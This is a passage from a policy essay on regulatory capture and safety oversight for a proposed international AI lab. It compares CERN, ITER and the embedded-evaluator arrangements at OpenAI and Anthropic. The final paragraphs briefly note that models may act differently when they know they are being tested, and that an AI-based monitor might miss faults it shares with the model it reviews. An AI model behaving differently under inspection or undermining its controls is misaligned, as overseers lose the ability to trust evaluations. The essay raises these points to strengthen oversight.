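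CERN's defenders could answer that the physics did not depend on trusting CERN. Giddings worked elsewhere, the main papers went through journals, and a committee of outside scientists reviewed the 2008 report. Other physicists published their own calculations, and anyone who had found a serious mistake would have become famous. A change of argument can also mean that reviewers listened to their critics. The outside committee was a weaker check than it sounds, though, because CERN's council appoints the committee's members on the recommendation of existing members, and most particle physicists wanted the collider to run.

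The published arguments answer Johnson well on the collider's safety, but similar arguments would be little help to an AI lab with secret models. Outsiders couldn't repeat the reviewers' work, and frontier AI has no natural counterpart to the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions that support the case for the collider.

The chance that the reviewers have made a mistake also limits how reassuring any review can be. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider to illustrate this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

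P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the example lab's reviewers calculate a one-in-a-billion risk from a training run, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million. That is about 100 times their estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. More precise calculations by the same people would hardly reduce it, but a second team using different methods might, if it didn't share their assumptions.

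The collider did have a serious accident, but it was a much more ordinary one, and the reviews of exotic dangers were not relevant to it. In September 2008, nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a large helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets and closed the machine for over a year.

### The regulator that stopped ITER

ITER, a fusion experiment in southern France, has an outside regulator with the power to stop it. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US are building it to test whether fusion could produce useful energy. Their treaty gives the organisation the usual legal immunities but obliges it to follow French law on nuclear safety. It therefore needed a licence from France, and the French regulator set "hold points" that it could not pass without permission.

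One of these came just before workers were due to weld together the sections of the reactor's doughnut-shaped steel vessel, a step that would be very hard to undo. In January 2022 the regulator refused to let the welding begin because the edges of the first sections did not match their specifications and ITER had not shown that it could weld them properly. The regulator also wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect workers from radiation, and that the building's foundations could bear the weight of any extra shielding.

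ITER already knew that the sections were out of shape, but the regulator refused to accept its assurance that the problem was manageable. Meanwhile, ITER's own tests had found leaks in cooling pipes on panels that fit around the vessel, and engineers traced the leaks to corrosion cracks. Late in 2022 ITER's new director, Pietro Barabaschi, announced that both problems needed major repairs. If the welding had gone ahead, the repairs would have been much harder.

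ITER removed the section it had already installed, repaired the edges and began replacing the pipes. It also agreed to present its safety case to the regulator in stages. In 2024 it proposed a new schedule that moved the start of research from 2025 to 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost. The regulator was responsible for only part of this, since the pandemic, late components and the cracked pipes had also caused delays. Crews started lowering repaired sections into place in 2025.

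ITER is a better precedent for the lab than CERN's reviews in one respect, because the people who said no did not work for the project. But the people ITER's radiation could harm were mainly in France, so a French regulator had good reason to be careful. A dangerous AI model could harm people everywhere, while the host country might get most of the lab's jobs and investment. If the host's regulator had the final say, the host could also use it to hurry or delay projects for national reasons, and the other members could do little about it.

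### Immunity, nationality and money

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts so that no member can control them through its judges. In an article on a possible "CERN for AI", Chatham House argues that CERN's immunities and direct government funding insulate it from political pressure in ways not possible for national laboratories. Immunity is an advantage if a member state is the likely captor, but a disadvantage if management is, because outsiders can't use the courts either. Two critics of CERN's collider sued in Hawaii in 2008, where they could at least target the US government's $531 million contribution. The judge dismissed the case without having to decide whether the collider was safe, because the American role was too small to bring the project under US environmental law.

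Immunity also makes threats against staff more effective. Employees of international organisations who lose their jobs generally have to complain to an internal or international tribunal instead of a local court, and some may also have to leave the country. Machen and colleagues found that *Doing Business* staff on short-term contracts feared losing the right to live in the US if Djankov turned against them. After reviewing its own safeguards, the IMF (2022) promised more protection against retaliation and let its ombudsperson hear complaints about undue influence from management or the board. An AI lab could go further and arrange for the host country to let dismissed reviewers stay for two years.

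| Mechanism | Immunity from national courts | National staffing | Reliance on a large contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Staff can't sue locally | A government can recall staff it has lent | A member can threaten to leave |
| Favours | Prosecutors may need the lab to waive immunity | A government can offer a good job at home | Management may do favours nobody requested |
| Shared outlook | Outsiders can't use lawsuits to obtain evidence that challenges it | A mix of nationalities may help, if their training differs too | Staff may defer to the member with the most experts |

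Governments often expect an international organisation to hire a fair number of their citizens. The United Nations, for instance, sets a target range for each country that depends partly on how much that country pays. If the example lab hired its 40 reviewers in proportion to the founders' shares in the Forethought plan, about 31 would be American, and three reviewers drawn by lot would all be American 45 per cent of the time. A rule against reviewing projects run by companies from one's own country would leave only nine people to review American companies' projects.

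Nationality alone doesn't make a reviewer an agent of their government. The risk that they will act as one is greater if that government lent them to the lab and will decide their next posting. Equal national quotas would prevent one nationality from dominating, but they wouldn't necessarily bring in different ideas. The IMF recruits around the world, and its evaluators still described its economists as a homogeneous group.

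Chatham House also thinks that CERN's mix of countries and disciplines protects it from capture by special interests, and that no single member can abuse its position, because each has one vote on the council. Germany, the largest contributor in 2022, paid about 20 per cent of the budget but had one vote in 23. The voting rule makes it hard for one government to dominate, but does less to restrain the laboratory. One of each country's two delegates represents its scientific interests, so half the delegates speak for the scientists who want to use the machines. About half of CERN's budget goes to companies in member states. At a lab with a similar arrangement, a safety halt could cost most of the council's members money at once.

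CERN's council bases contributions on national income, so members have fewer chances to ask for something in return for paying. At the World Bank, the alleged pressure over China's ranking came during a negotiation over capital. The lab's members could commit their money for ten years, so that the authority wouldn't be reviewing a model while its largest backer was deciding whether to pay. But negotiations would restart around the ninth year. Staggering the renewal dates would help a lab with ten equal contributors, but not one that got half its money from the US.

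## Safety committees and resident evaluators at AI companies

Two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each set up a permanent body near the top of the company that does some of the work of the example lab's safety authority. These bodies are meant to protect the public from pressure for profit. Since autumn 2026, both companies have also let outside evaluators work in their offices.

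### The committee and the trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. The company's board created it in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, but he left the committee that September. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that let the committee halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The terms mention releases but not training runs, which the example lab's authority could also refuse.

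The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, and the foundation's board chooses its members. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The foundation's main asset was a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, so it gains when releases go well, though it has to spend the money on its charitable mission. The restructuring terms forbid the company's directors to consider shareholders' profits when they decide on safety, but outsiders can't easily check what directors consider. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. If it hadn't, it may never have needed to, or it may have been reluctant to try.

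Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more financially independent but further removed from decisions. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who now pick their successors. The trustees don't vote on individual models, so they could stop one only through the directors they chose. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Signal and Syntax, a news site, reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its "independent governance body", presumably the trust, a bigger role in outside reviews of its risk reports.

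Formal powers may also fail when someone uses them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then answered to no shareholders, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The directors had complained about Altman's candour, not about a dangerous model, so this was a poor test of their power over safety. But many employees owned shares and expected to sell some at a high price. If the example lab's council dismissed its director, the researchers might also be able to overrule it by leaving.

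### Outsiders with desks

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was trying to become a resident evaluator when it wrote the paper, but Hastings-Woodhouse makes much the same argument for on-site safety staff.

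In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received desks and company equipment. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, whose closeness to the banks has had mixed results.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, working on questions agreed with the company. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI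 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within set categories | OpenAI can remove confidential details |
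| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Power to stop a training run or release | None | None |
| How long it lasts | As long as Anthropic keeps it going | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

The companies can let an arrangement lapse rather than dismiss an evaluator who annoys them. Both companies have made public pledges, including one to the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so dropping a well-known evaluator would be embarrassing. But they could switch to a friendlier evaluator and still keep those pledges.

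### What METR could publish

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, one of METR's first reports, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report.

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the set categories announced in October. The redaction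 was heavier this time, probably because METR had seen many more secrets, so readers got less of the evidence behind a better-informed verdict.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left out that disagreement with the company. One published disagreement can't show how many other doubts the evaluators toned down, though, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

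In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies rarely make claims about risk in a form that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If so, auditors have no agreed standard to apply, and the public has to trust their judgement without seeing what they based it on.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a dispute over publication that preceded these agreements. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said something similar. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. That fear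 is reasonable, but another source pointed out that readers may need information the companies regard as secret to judge a risk. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reports that Anthropic still signs off on reports by firms new to the work.

Ten governments would probably guard the example lab's secrets even more closely. The council could let management propose redactions but have somebody else, such as a small panel cleared to read everything, rule on them. The authority could also have the right to say publicly that a conclusion rests on redacted evidence, as METR did.

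Apollo insisted on a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and has already used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so it might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Carmen Segarra had no such right at the New York Fed and made secret recordings. As with Boeing and the FAA, withholding information from a supervisor is a different problem from winning it over. OpenAI's restrictions may make Apollo less effective, but an evaluator that complains publicly about its access doesn't look captured.

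### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, much as Gujarat's factories paid their own auditors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic accepts that paying its own evaluator isn't ideal and would prefer pooled or government funding (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including by funding them.

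METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Donations can also make an evaluator dependent on its donors. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety groups funded by people who got rich from Anthropic become less able to say that Anthropic should be restrained, even if nobody asks them to keep quiet. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture without evidence that a donor had steered the findings, but it is still a reason for an evaluator to have many donors.

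### Examiners with the power to say no

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar, told CNBC that bank examiners can do much more than write reports, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). American bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close it. Hill thought that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, those evaluators look a lot like an internal compliance department. In the same report, Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can force a company to make an informed decision before release.

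The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would come closer to the banking model by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also create a regulator able to block dangerous models and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

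If the evaluators came from the government, the company would no longer control who examines it or who pays the examiners. But they would answer to a government that might want its own companies to win. Courts and elections provide some check on that in a national system. In the international lab, evaluators sent by one member state could give that state an early view of everyone else's research, so the council would have to appoint them jointly.

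### What a resignation shows

Employees know things that evaluators may never see, and some have left in protest. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

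Resigning from a well-paid job is good evidence that someone means what they say. Robinson was also in a position to know how OpenAI wrote about its own risks. But a broken culture could come from haste, poor management or an honest disagreement about danger, and the resignation alone can't show which. To support a charge of capture, Robinson would need to identify a finding that somebody changed and who pressed for the change.

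A lack of resignations is even harder to interpret. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report, but until then outsiders could have mistaken former employees' silence for satisfaction with the company.

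In October 2026 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose skills and some credibility, which might make them slow down. But the people left to judge the models would be less worried on average. If 12 of the example lab's 40 reviewers are especially cautious and the authority draws three by lot for each run, at least one of the three will be especially cautious about 67 per cent of the time. If eight of the 12 leave and less cautious people replace them, the figure falls to about 28 per cent. A reviewer with the power to refuse a run has a stronger reason to stay than a company researcher who can only advise.

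### Research on capture in AI policy

Academic work on AI and capture has mostly looked at how companies influence governments. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten influence over academics. Seven described something like Kwak's idea that officials defer to people with high status. The experts mainly feared that capture would leave AI with too little regulation, or with rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews don't measure how often such influence occurred.

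Other writers fear that companies will welcome regulation and use it against their rivals. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that some proposed safety rules would let established firms add to their power and wealth. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that laws written for new technologies tend to protect the largest companies. He would rather have courts apply general rules on harm and fraud, but this approach would help little with an international lab that had immunity from national courts.

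*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety work, including evaluations and alignment techniques, which are meant to make models behave as intended, to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Resident evaluators could serve the same purpose if their presence persuaded legislators that no regulator was needed, much as Richard Olney expected the railroad commission to satisfy the public. The paper identifies a danger but does not show that the evaluations are useless. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold were useful whatever Anthropic's reasons for giving it access.

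These theories make different predictions, and so far there is little evidence to choose between them. Tran and colleagues made one of the few attempts to test capture in AI policy with data. They counted public comments and found little support for capture through comments alone.

Competition between supervisors is another possible remedy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and it would need them because a developer choosing its certifier, like a Gujarat factory choosing its auditor, would be tempted to pick a lenient one.

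### What is different about AI

Frontier AI is a small field. Paul Christiano, for example, led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR later split off, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Someone with that history may be unusually well qualified to supervise an AI company, but will also know many of the people under review. One idea in the talks that Reuters described was to ban evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

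Owning shares in their employer makes it harder for staff to be impartial. Anthropic says that outside evaluators should own no equity in a company they evaluate, but its own employees can own equity in Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he planned to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's shares lost their value, but accepted some risk that they would distort his incentives. A reader objected that anyone who might have to call a model unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by doing so.

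Reviewers may also need the lab's own models to do their work, which has no close parallel in banking or nuclear power. Suppose a model helps the 40 reviewers search a million log entries and finds nine in ten of the faults that testers have planted. It might be much worse at finding a fault that it shares with the model under review, and the test wouldn't reveal this unless the testers had thought to plant that fault. A model from another developer would be a better check, but management might refuse to let it read secret logs. If the lab had a monopoly on frontier training, any outside model would be weaker.

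An AI model may also behave differently during an inspection, whereas a reactor's pipes corrode at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. Evaluators inside a company can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, but only if the company lets them see the records.
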